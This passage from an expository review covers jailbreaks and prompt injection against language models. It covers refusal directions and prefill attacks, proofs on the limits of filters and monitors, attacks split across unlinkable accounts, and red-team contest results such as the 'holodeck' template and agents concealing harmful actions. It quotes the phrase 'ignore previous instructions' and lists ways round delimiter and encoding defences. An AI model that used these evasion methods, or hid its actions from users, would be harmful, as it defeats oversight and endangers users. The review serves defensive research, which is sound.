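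Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Roughly a quarter to a third of the persona jailbreaks would still work. The researchers chose the best settings using the same tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new attacks. Only someone who runs the model can apply the method, because it changes the model's internal processing.

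The evidence on conversations is correlational. One message asked Qwen to play a character, and the next made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39–0.52. The kind of character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

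### Refusal and the first words of a reply

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found a direction for refusal itself in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They did this at many points in the model and kept the direction that best controlled refusal.

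The researchers tested 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from the models' internal numbers made them answer many harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights, which cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and had little effect on most tests of ability.

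A chat user can't edit the weights, but text may have a similar effect. In a small Qwen model, a nonsense string added to harmful requests suppressed the same direction and drew the model's attention away from the request. The test used only one string on one model, so it doesn't show that role-play works the same way.

According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues later found many directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

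Refusal also depends heavily on how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B each with its own version after chat and safety training. Both versions were given harmful requests with harmful answers, and the paper measured how much their predictions differed at each token of the answers. The differences were largest in the first few tokens, which suggests that safety training had mainly taught the models to begin with a refusal.

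The researchers tested this by writing the start of the reply themselves. Without safety training, Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests, but to only 5.4% when its reply had to begin "I cannot fulfill". When they started the reply with part of a harmful answer instead, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as that part got longer. This shallow safety training helps explain why telling GPT-4 to start with an agreeable phrase made it more compliant.

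Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into a reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a newer training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one at tokens 20–100 of a reply.

A model that has begun a harmful answer may still carry a signal that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a reply, the role tag that normally opens an assistant message, and applying a probe at that tag. The probe detected harmful content much more clearly at the inserted tag than at the latest token of the answer, and the signal grew stronger as the harmful reply got longer.

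## What has been proved about the limits of defence

An experiment can show that a defence fails, but it can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. A proof can cover every possible attack, or every defence of a certain kind, but it applies to real systems only as far as its assumptions hold for them. Researchers have published such proofs, most of them short, about programs that rewrite prompts, models that process instructions and data together, monitors, output filters and training.

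### Rewriting prompts before the model reads them

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that rewrites each prompt before passing it to the model. In the mail assistant example, the program might reword suspicious sentences in incoming mail.

Let X be the set of all prompts. A function f gives each prompt x a score for how unsafe the model's response to it would be, and x is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The defence is a function D that maps each prompt to a prompt. D is continuous if small changes to x cause only small changes to D(x). It preserves utility if D(x) = x for every safe prompt x, and is complete if f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt x.

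The theorem states that no D can have all three properties if X contains both safe and unsafe prompts, f is continuous, and X is connected, meaning that it forms a single piece without gaps. (X must also meet a technical condition that ordinary spaces of numbers satisfy.)

For example, suppose that each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its score is that number, and the threshold is 0.5. The defence D leaves 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged because they are safe. D is continuous, so it can't jump at 0.5, and D(0.5) must be 0.5, the value these results approach. The prompt 0.5 therefore passes through unchanged, and its score is at the threshold, not below it.

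The general proof works the same way. The prompts that a continuous D leaves unchanged form a closed set, which is a set that includes its own edge. This set contains every safe prompt, so it also contains the edge of the safe region. In a connected space, that edge contains at least one prompt. D must leave that prompt unchanged, although its score is exactly τ and safe scores are strictly below τ.

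In the example, this failure does no harm. A defence that lowers every number above 0.5 to 0.5 is continuous, changes no safe prompt and never lets a score exceed the threshold. A developer who sets the threshold slightly below the level of real harm loses almost nothing. Bhatt and colleagues accept this point, and *The Engineering Prescription*, on the project's website, recommends choosing the threshold τ so that the model politely refuses there.

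A stronger theorem shows that a whole region of unsafe prompts can survive the defence. It requires the score to rise faster at the edge of the safe region than the defence can lower it, or

G > ℓ(K + 1),

where G is the steepness of the score at the edge, K is the most by which the defence can multiply the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the largest change in score per unit of distance that the defence moves a prompt. In the one-dimensional example, any defence that moves a prompt has ℓ = G = 1, so the condition never holds.

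Bhatt and colleagues checked this theorem on scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a grid of 82 kinds of prompt that differed in how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. They calculated the effect of a smooth defence that moved prompts almost entirely sideways, between points with similar scores. The theorem predicted that three points would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. A discontinuous defence that could move prompts up to eight steps across the grid left none unsafe.

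The most important assumption is continuity, which fits text poorly because prompts are sequences of separate tokens. *From Discrete to Continuous*, another page on the project's website, replies that any finite table of scored prompts is consistent with some continuous function f, and that the theorem therefore applies to every continuous defence. But this doesn't show that a defence must be continuous, since a filter can pass one sentence and block another that differs by a single word.

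Bhatt and colleagues also proved a version for finite sets of prompts that doesn't assume continuity. In this version, a complete defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A good defence should do this. For example, a program that removes a planted sentence from an email produces the same text as if the attacker had never added it.

Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the theorems. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real prompts satisfy the assumptions.

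The paper lists several defences that the theorem doesn't cover, including systems that reject a prompt instead of rewriting it, blocklists and classifiers with a sharp cut-off, output filters, safety training, changes to the model's architecture, and human review. *Limitations & Counter-examples* adds that a defence can be continuous and complete if it replaces every prompt with the same safe one, though this makes the model useless. The paper's introduction gives input classifiers as an example of the defences it addresses, but the theorem doesn't cover a classifier that blocks whatever it flags.

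### Instructions and data in the same computation

A system can reject bad prompts only if it can identify them. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that no mechanism inside a standard language model can guarantee perfect protection, because the model processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way.

They define perfect protection as a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. Let s be the developer's instructions, and let u and u′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning. The property holds if

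C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

for every s and every such pair, where C is the set of probabilities the model gives to its control decisions, such as refusing, calling a tool or saving something to memory. The model may refuse a request because of what it means. But translating the request, encoding it or adding meaningless characters must not change the probability of refusal at all.

The argument combines three results. The first concerns a classifier that tries to work out from the model's internal numbers whether text is trusted. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

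½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. If TV is 0.9, even the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time. For single tokens, overlap is easy to prove, since the word "the" starts with the same numbers in an instruction as in an email. In later layers, where the numbers also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume overlap. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, but their measure can fall short of its maximum even when two groups are completely separate.

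They also argue that role tags can't solve the problem, because an attacker can write the same tags. An attacker can do this only if the application lets untrusted text contain the special tokens. The experiments in which writing style overrode correct tags are better evidence that tags are not enough.

The second result is that untrusted text affects control decisions. At each layer, the model updates a token's numbers using a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. If it gave an email no weight, it couldn't summarise the email. This proves that the email has some influence, but not that an attacker can use it to make the model take an action the attacker chooses.

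The third result is that training on a finite number of examples can't certify how a model will behave across the unlimited ways to write the same thing. Pant and colleagues conclude from these results that no mechanism working only within the shared computation can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

The last step of the proof concludes that the property must fail for some pair of texts, but this doesn't follow. The lack of a guarantee that the property holds for every pair doesn't show that it fails for any of them. For example, a model that refuses every request has the property exactly, even though it processes all text together.

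The property also differs from what most people would mean by preventing prompt injection. A mail assistant satisfies the definition if it forwards the invoice whenever an email tells it to, regardless of how the email is worded. An assistant that never forwards the invoice still violates the definition if rewording the email makes it slightly more likely to refuse the user's request for a summary.

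In Pant and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five injection attempts. Earlier work that they cite gives better evidence that real models violate the property. In that work, models that had refused harmful requests complied when a meaningless string was added. The theorem doesn't apply to architectures that keep the two kinds of text apart, or to systems where a program outside the model authorises its actions.

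### Split requests from unlinkable accounts

A program outside the model may also receive too little information to detect a split request. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves this for defences that judge each request alone. If a fragment could belong to either a harmful task or an honest one, no such defence can guarantee that every attack fails and still help the honest user.

A monitor that stores earlier requests can do better if it can link the ones that belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who split a task across accounts that the service can't link, then combine the answers elsewhere.

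Suppose one account asks for the first letter of the secret word, another for its length and a third for the purpose of the object it names. In one case, a single person controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who each want one answer. The requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, so any monitor, however powerful, makes the same decisions in both. If it allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first case. If it blocks any of them, it wrongly blocks a stranger in the second. Checking the answers before releasing them doesn't help, because they are identical too.

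Sun and colleagues also calculated how many honest requests a monitor must block to stop a given share of attacks. They assumed that the attacker makes one attempt at each part and that nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from honest requests for the same part. The lowest attack success rate any monitor can then guarantee is

max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the average number of these honest requests that it blocks. To find D, take the part of each task that the fewest honest users request, and add up those numbers. If a task has three parts, and honest users request them 40, 10 and 25 times, D is 10. Stopping the attack every time costs 10 blocked honest requests, and stopping it half the time costs five on average.

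The result depends on the assumption that honest requests look the same as the attacker's. In the paper's data, if honest users also arrive through new accounts, a monitor with exact information about what each request provides must wrongly block 17.5% of matched requests to stop every attack. If honest users keep recognisable accounts, the monitor can block the new accounts instead, wrongly blocking about 0.8% of requests.

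Even that advantage shrinks when attackers can retry. If the monitor is limited to blocking 1% of matched requests, the attack success rate rises from zero with one attempt at each part to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Part of this rise comes from counting every blocked request, including honest users' retries. If the limit instead applies to the share of honest users who never get an answer, the best possible protection doesn't depend on the number of retries.

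To test actual monitors, the researchers built 91 programming tasks that models refused when asked directly. The tasks had 365 parts in total, and language models wrote 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. Programs checked that the answers to these requests did the same job. The limits were 1% wrongful blocking for these matched requests and 0.5% for unrelated ones. None of the ten policies tested stayed within both limits and stopped the attacks. One of the ten was no defence at all, and another had an exact list of which requests supplied which parts. The table shows five results on 21 tasks reserved for evaluation, with one attempt per part:

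| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched honest requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge model with a summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Exact list of parts, with all users' requests pooled | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

TwinGate had caught most split goals in its designers' test. In this test, however, many honest users asked for exactly what the attacker needed, and TwinGate blocked nothing at the setting chosen to stay within the limits. On 11 other families of tasks, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

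These rates depend on how often honest users ask for the same parts, which public data don't show. When honest users made only one such request for each of the attacker's, attacks against the monitor with the summary succeeded 39.8% of the time on the first attempt and 84.2% by the fifth. All the judge models in the test had only 2 billion parameters. A larger model might identify the parts more reliably, but even the exact list couldn't show whose answers would be combined.

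The proof implies that a defender must either get more information or make attacks harder to carry out. Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts reliably, requiring payment, limiting request rates and controlling how people use the answers. Each of these measures makes the service less open or less private for honest users too.

### Judging an output by its meaning

A model can also give a forbidden answer in a single reply that a filter can't interpret. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge text by its meaning and replace forbidden text with permitted text, such as a refusal.

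The first argument by Glukhov and colleagues applies to text that contains a computer program. Under Rice's theorem, from 1953, no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly classify every program as permitted or forbidden. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A filter could also block every program it fails to verify, which would be safe but stop many harmless programs.

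Their second argument applies to texts of limited length and relies on codes. For example, a user could ask the bot to move each letter of the secret word one place along the alphabet. The bot would write "mboufso", and a filter searching for "lantern" would find nothing. Since the user can reverse the code, the reply has the same meaning as the word itself, so the filter should forbid it too.

The theorem states that if the model can apply any reversible code to its output, and the filter can't determine which codes the user can reverse, then the filter must permit either every text or none. To prove this, suppose that the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Take equal numbers of each and pair them up. Swapping the texts in each pair is a reversible code, so any permitted text in a pair could be the coded form of a forbidden one. The user might be able to reverse this code, so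 the filter must forbid the permitted text as well, which is a contradiction.

The theorem requires a filter to forbid any text that a user could decode into something harmful. The filter would have to forbid "It may rain" because some code uses it to mean "lantern", though a user who writes that code must already know the word. Ordinary ciphers don't require this knowledge, but they usually produce gibberish, which a filter can block.

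A user can avoid gibberish by asking for the answer one bit at a time. Even if the model may only reply "yes" or "no", 35 replies can spell a seven-letter word at five bits per letter. Examining the user's questions offers the best chance of stopping this, and the output theorem doesn't cover filters that read both questions and replies. Glukhov and colleagues argue that such filters are still limited by Rice's theorem and vulnerable to split requests.

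*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) concludes that filtering takes too much computation under certain cryptographic assumptions. The paper draws on time-lock puzzles, which take a preset amount of time to solve. A filter that must run much faster than the model might be unable to solve a puzzle that the model can solve.

### Behaviour that training leaves in the model

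Filters would matter less if training could remove unwanted behaviour completely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can still bring out a behaviour that training has only made rare.

They describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well and α is the initial weight of the bad source. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and P₋ averages γ or lower, where γ is negative, after any prompt. The two sources must also remain distinguishable. Each new sentence written by P₋ must, on average, add more than β to the logarithm of how much more likely the text is under P₋ than under P₊.

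The theorem states that for any α above zero, and any small margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences needed is at most

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β.

The proof treats the model as if it were working out which source wrote the text so far. Suppose the bad source starts with a weight of one in a million and is ten times as likely as the good source to produce each sentence in the prompt. After six sentences, the two sources have about equal weight. After nine, the bad source has about a thousand times the weight of the good one, so it largely determines what comes next.

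With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about nine sentences. If training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only three more sentences. Generating a thousand replies and choosing the best-behaved one also adds three.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, using a copy trained to be disagreeable in place of P₋. After about three sentences from this copy, the original model began to write disagreeable text, roughly as the theory predicted. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version before that training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

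The theorem requires a source within the model that keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable however long the text becomes. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, but a small chance of a bad sentence does not establish that such a source exists, or that α is above zero. Nobody has shown that current models contain one, and the disagreeable copy was only a substitute.

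The proof also builds its prompt from text that the bad source would write, which an input filter might detect. Limiting prompt length can help. The framework does not cover methods that change a model's internal numbers while it runs, such as activation capping.

### What the proofs imply about success rates

A proof that no defence is perfect applies equally to a defence that fails on one prompt in a billion and one that fails on half of all prompts. It doesn't rule out reducing the failure rate, and the large differences between companies in the verse experiment suggest that developers can do so. Of the five results, only the one for unlinkable accounts leads directly to a success rate, which depends on the mix of honest traffic and on how much wrongful blocking the service accepts.

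The proofs show that some promises can't be kept. For example, a provider can't promise both to stop every request split across unlinkable accounts and never to block an honest user who asks for the same thing.

Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will find the 1% that gets through. This is a reasonable rule when an attacker can easily keep trying. But if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working, a hundred attempts have only about a 0.01% chance of producing a success, and the attacker might give up. However, an attacker can also send the same email to many people. If the email tells mail assistants to forward an invoice, and 0.01% of the million assistants that read it comply, about a hundred will forward one.

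## Public attack contests

The proofs do not establish how hard it is to find a working attack. Public contests provide some evidence, because they offer many people money to find one.

### What a contest measures

In a contest, attackers can revise their text after seeing how the model responds, which a fixed test set doesn't allow. Automated attackers can do this too, but hundreds of people start with different ideas and can copy each other's successful attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends contests for this reason, particularly for models that already resist known attacks.

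A contest's rules affect what entrants look for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest on AgentDojo tasks with ten models and five defences. The top scorer won $8,000, and each challenge had a $200 prize for the shortest working attack. Anyone could take over that prize by finding a shorter one, so entrants had a reason to keep working on challenges that others had already broken. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while the paper's automated attacks only had to get the agent to complete the attacker's task.

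Contests are less controlled than laboratory tests. Entrants choose which models to attack and how often, so the success rate per attempt depends on who takes part.

### From HackAPrompt to agents

In the HackAPrompt contest, 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). Each of the ten challenges was a developer's prompt with a gap, such as an instruction to translate a sentence into Spanish. Entrants filled the gap with text meant to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Some challenges also filtered the input.

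*Tensor Trust* (2023) describes an online game in which players both attacked and defended. A defender wrote instructions telling a model to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code. Attackers, who could see neither the instructions nor the code, tried to make the model grant access anyway or reveal the code. Many of the attacks also worked on models they weren't written for. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) explains that defenders could read every attack on their own account, so they could repair their instructions and reuse successful attacks against others.

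Both contests tested direct injection, whereas entrants in LLMail-Inject sent emails to a simulated mail assistant, trying to make it send a message the user hadn't asked for. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 208,095 different attacks from 839 participants. The organisers varied the model, the defences and how the assistant selected emails to read, so in some versions a retrieval program also had to select the attacker's email.

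*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues, covers a larger contest held in March and April 2025. Entrants used chat messages and planted text to attack agents running on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 led an agent to break a policy. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on results from Gray Swan's contest platform, Zou reported that every agent failed and that 15–50% of attacks also worked on other models.

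Some of these attacks later became a fixed benchmark, which soon stopped being useful for testing leading models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic reported that an attacker using this benchmark had a 9.6% chance of success after 100 tries. It noted that the attacks had been written for earlier models, and it later dropped the benchmark.

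### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large contest required attackers to hide what they had done. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times across 41 scenarios.

Each scenario began partway through a conversation. In one, a user had asked a mail assistant to check for urgent messages, and the entrant wrote part of a marketing email that the assistant was about to read. The goal was to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The agent then had one turn and could use several tools during it.

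An attack normally had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model scored the agent's final reply. To pass, the reply had to avoid revealing the attack, and in some scenarios it also had to give a convincing false explanation. The judge model's input did not include the planted text, so that text could not influence the verdict directly. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

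Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read an agent's final reply rather than the long log of its actions. This requirement also lowers the reported success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the concealment check in 23.7% of such cases, so its reported rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures matter more for harm that can't be undone, such as forwarding an invoice, because admitting the action in the reply doesn't reverse it.

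Gemini's 8.5% and Opus 4.5's 0.5% were the highest and lowest attack success rates among the 13 models. Opus looks much less secure if we count scenarios instead of attempts. Entrants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and they broke Gemini in all 37. Opus received about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, entrants would have broken Opus in about 80% of scenarios instead of 35%. Its weaknesses were therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios, although uneven effort across scenarios could have a similar effect.

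Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools through text (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. The order varied by model, and Gemini was most vulnerable when operating a computer, at 16.2%.

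More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. The correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. With 13 models, a correlation would need to be about 0.55 in size to be statistically significant, so the contest doesn't establish a link, though a moderate one remains possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

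Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted more attacks. OpenAI's models don't follow this pattern in *INFUSE*, where attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

### Attacks that work on other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

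| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The attacks that had beaten Opus worked about as well on other companies' models as on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these attacks exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks. The scenarios may also explain part of the difference. All 44 attacks in the first row come from scenarios where somebody had beaten Opus, and those scenarios may have been easier to attack on every model.

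An attacker who sends one email to many people usually doesn't know which models will read it. These results suggest that the attacker should test the text against the most resistant model available. They also make it more plausible that an injection could spread between assistants built on different models without anyone rewording it.

Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly identical wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks based on one template, which worked in 21 scenarios on nine models. They call it "holodeck", after the simulation room in *Star Trek*. The planted text describes the surrounding conversation as a computer-generated simulation and imitates a control panel for it. Models tended to treat the instructions on the panel as if they came from someone with special authority.

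This combines role-play framing with indirect injection, since an attacker plants the false frame and the user never sees it. An attacker targeting the mail assistant might send an email claiming that the inbox belongs to a game and that the email contains the game's settings. If the model accepts this, it treats the user's request as part of the story, and the attacker's text seems to outrank that request.

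A single entrant wrote all 63 attacks. The group contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often the template failed. Across the contest, attacks framed as a simulation, game or story succeeded 3.7% of the time, only slightly above the average of 3.2%, so the template's wording seems to have mattered more than its framing. Fake reasoning was the most successful of 27 strategies, at 4.3%, and emotional appeals were the least successful, at 1.6%. A language model sorted the attempts and usually assigned several strategies to each, so small differences between strategies mean little.

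### From contest rates to real attacks

The contest's success rates are not an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, although Dziemian and colleagues describe them as one. They are right that entrants had an advantage, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which tools the agent has. But the rates include every failed draft, whereas an attacker with a copy of the assistant can rehearse and send only the version that worked. Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% reflects how hard it was to find a working attack. Once somebody had found one, it worked again at least half the time. The number of successes also rose steadily throughout the contest, so entrants had not run out of attacks.

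Other conditions make the results harder to apply to deployed products. The organisers switched off reasoning for ten of the 13 models and asked companies to turn off their filters. Reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2, which followed 30% of the replayed attacks with it and 35% without it. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, the share of attacks that succeeded with reasoning on fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in a browser. Switching reasoning off could therefore have raised or lowered the contest's attack success rates.

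The 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts. This imbalance probably doesn't explain the ranking of models, since most models faced between 130 and 160 different people and the organisers hid the models' names. Several companies whose models took part helped sponsor the contest, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed it. The hidden names make it unlikely that entrants favoured any company.

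### Rounds with 2026 models

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The first round of 2026 had 28 new scenarios. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that 1,130 attacks from this round, chosen because they worked on several models, gave an attacker the following chances of success within 15 tries:

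| Model | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models in their publicly available form, which would tend to favour its competitors. But the tests replayed a fixed set of earlier attacks.

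A one-week contest of live attacks, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, gave a similar ranking. Entrants attacked hidden models in 11 new scenarios, with the Claude models and GPT-5.5 set to high reasoning effort. Success per attempt was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% for the weakest model. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because each entrant could now submit only one successful attack per scenario and model. The entrant who wrote the holodeck attacks had previously scored repeatedly with small variations.

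Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied in that contest but differed greatly when Anthropic replayed browser attacks that professional testers had developed against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. With reasoning on and safeguards off, the attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5. The contest had no separate category for browser agents, so a model could have a low overall rate there and still have a serious weakness elsewhere.

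Willison (2026) discusses an informal challenge in which people emailed 6,000 attacks to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and none extracted its secret. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the result would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. It is weak evidence about attackers with better methods. Willison accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

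Contest attacks also help train automated attackers. Gray Swan trained its program Shade partly on contest attacks, and Reflection hired the company to use it on Beam, an open-weight model. In Reflection's own tests, a single fixed injection had succeeded against Beam in only 3.1% and 3.6% of runs. Shade attacked different tasks, with up to 200 tries per scenario. Few of its attempts succeeded, but it found at least one working injection in most scenarios.

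Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan contest in which people attack production agents, including the software companies have built around their models.

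## Tests of the filters and markers an application can add

A developer who builds an application on another company's model can't retrain it, but can filter, mark or rearrange the text it receives. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns developers not to expect such measures to stop prompt injection completely. David C set out the Centre's argument in December 2025, starting from SQL injection, the older attack that inspired the name "prompt injection".

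### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection doesn't

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and it pastes whatever a visitor types into a command. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then add a command of their own, and the database runs both.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name to look up. This works for every possible input, so the developer doesn't have to recognise attacks.

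A language model has no input slot whose contents it always treats as data. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden sentence telling a recruiter's model to approve it. The application can label the CV as data, but the model predicts the next token from both the label and the CV. The label can make the model less likely to obey the hidden sentence, but it can't rule that out.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. This doesn't follow just from the fact that models predict the next token, since a model could in principle learn to ignore planted text almost every time. But that would depend on the model's training, which the application's developer doesn't control.

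David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and it overwrites the bills. The compiler can prevent this by checking each file name against the permissions of the user who supplied it.

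That check works because the compiler can identify where the file name came from. But when a mail assistant writes a call to forward an invoice, nothing in the call shows whether the user's request or a stranger's email prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do.

### Lists of banned phrases

The simplest filter blocks any document containing a phrase typical of attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against this because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Attackers already use many of them. Chen and colleagues sorted 38,675 injections, most of them from live websites, and put only 11% in the category named after that phrase. About the same share contained no English.

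Broader patterns catch more attacks but match more ordinary text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that one set of patterns wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and 31.8% in another, where ordinary combinations of verbs and administrative terms triggered the patterns. A phrase list would also block a security newsletter that quotes an attack to warn its readers.

### Marking outside text

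An application can mark a document as untrusted instead of blocking it. In the basic method, the application puts symbols called delimiters before and after the outside text and instructs the model, in the system prompt, not to obey anything between them. *RAISED* describes a version for agents in which the application wraps every tool response this way, so a mail assistant would receive each email between « and ».

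Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tested delimiters and two stronger methods in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, and called all three spotlighting. They wrote 1,000 documents containing variations of one attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. The results below are for GPT-3.5 Turbo summarising the documents.

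| Method | What the application does | Attack success | How an attacker could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delimiting | Puts symbols before and after the text | Fell from about 60% to about 30% | Include the closing symbol in the planted text |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a symbol such as ^ | Fell from about 50% to 3.1% | Write the attack without spaces |
| Encoding | Converts the text into a code such as Base64 | Fell to 0.0% | If the code is a simple cipher, write text that the cipher turns into a plain command |

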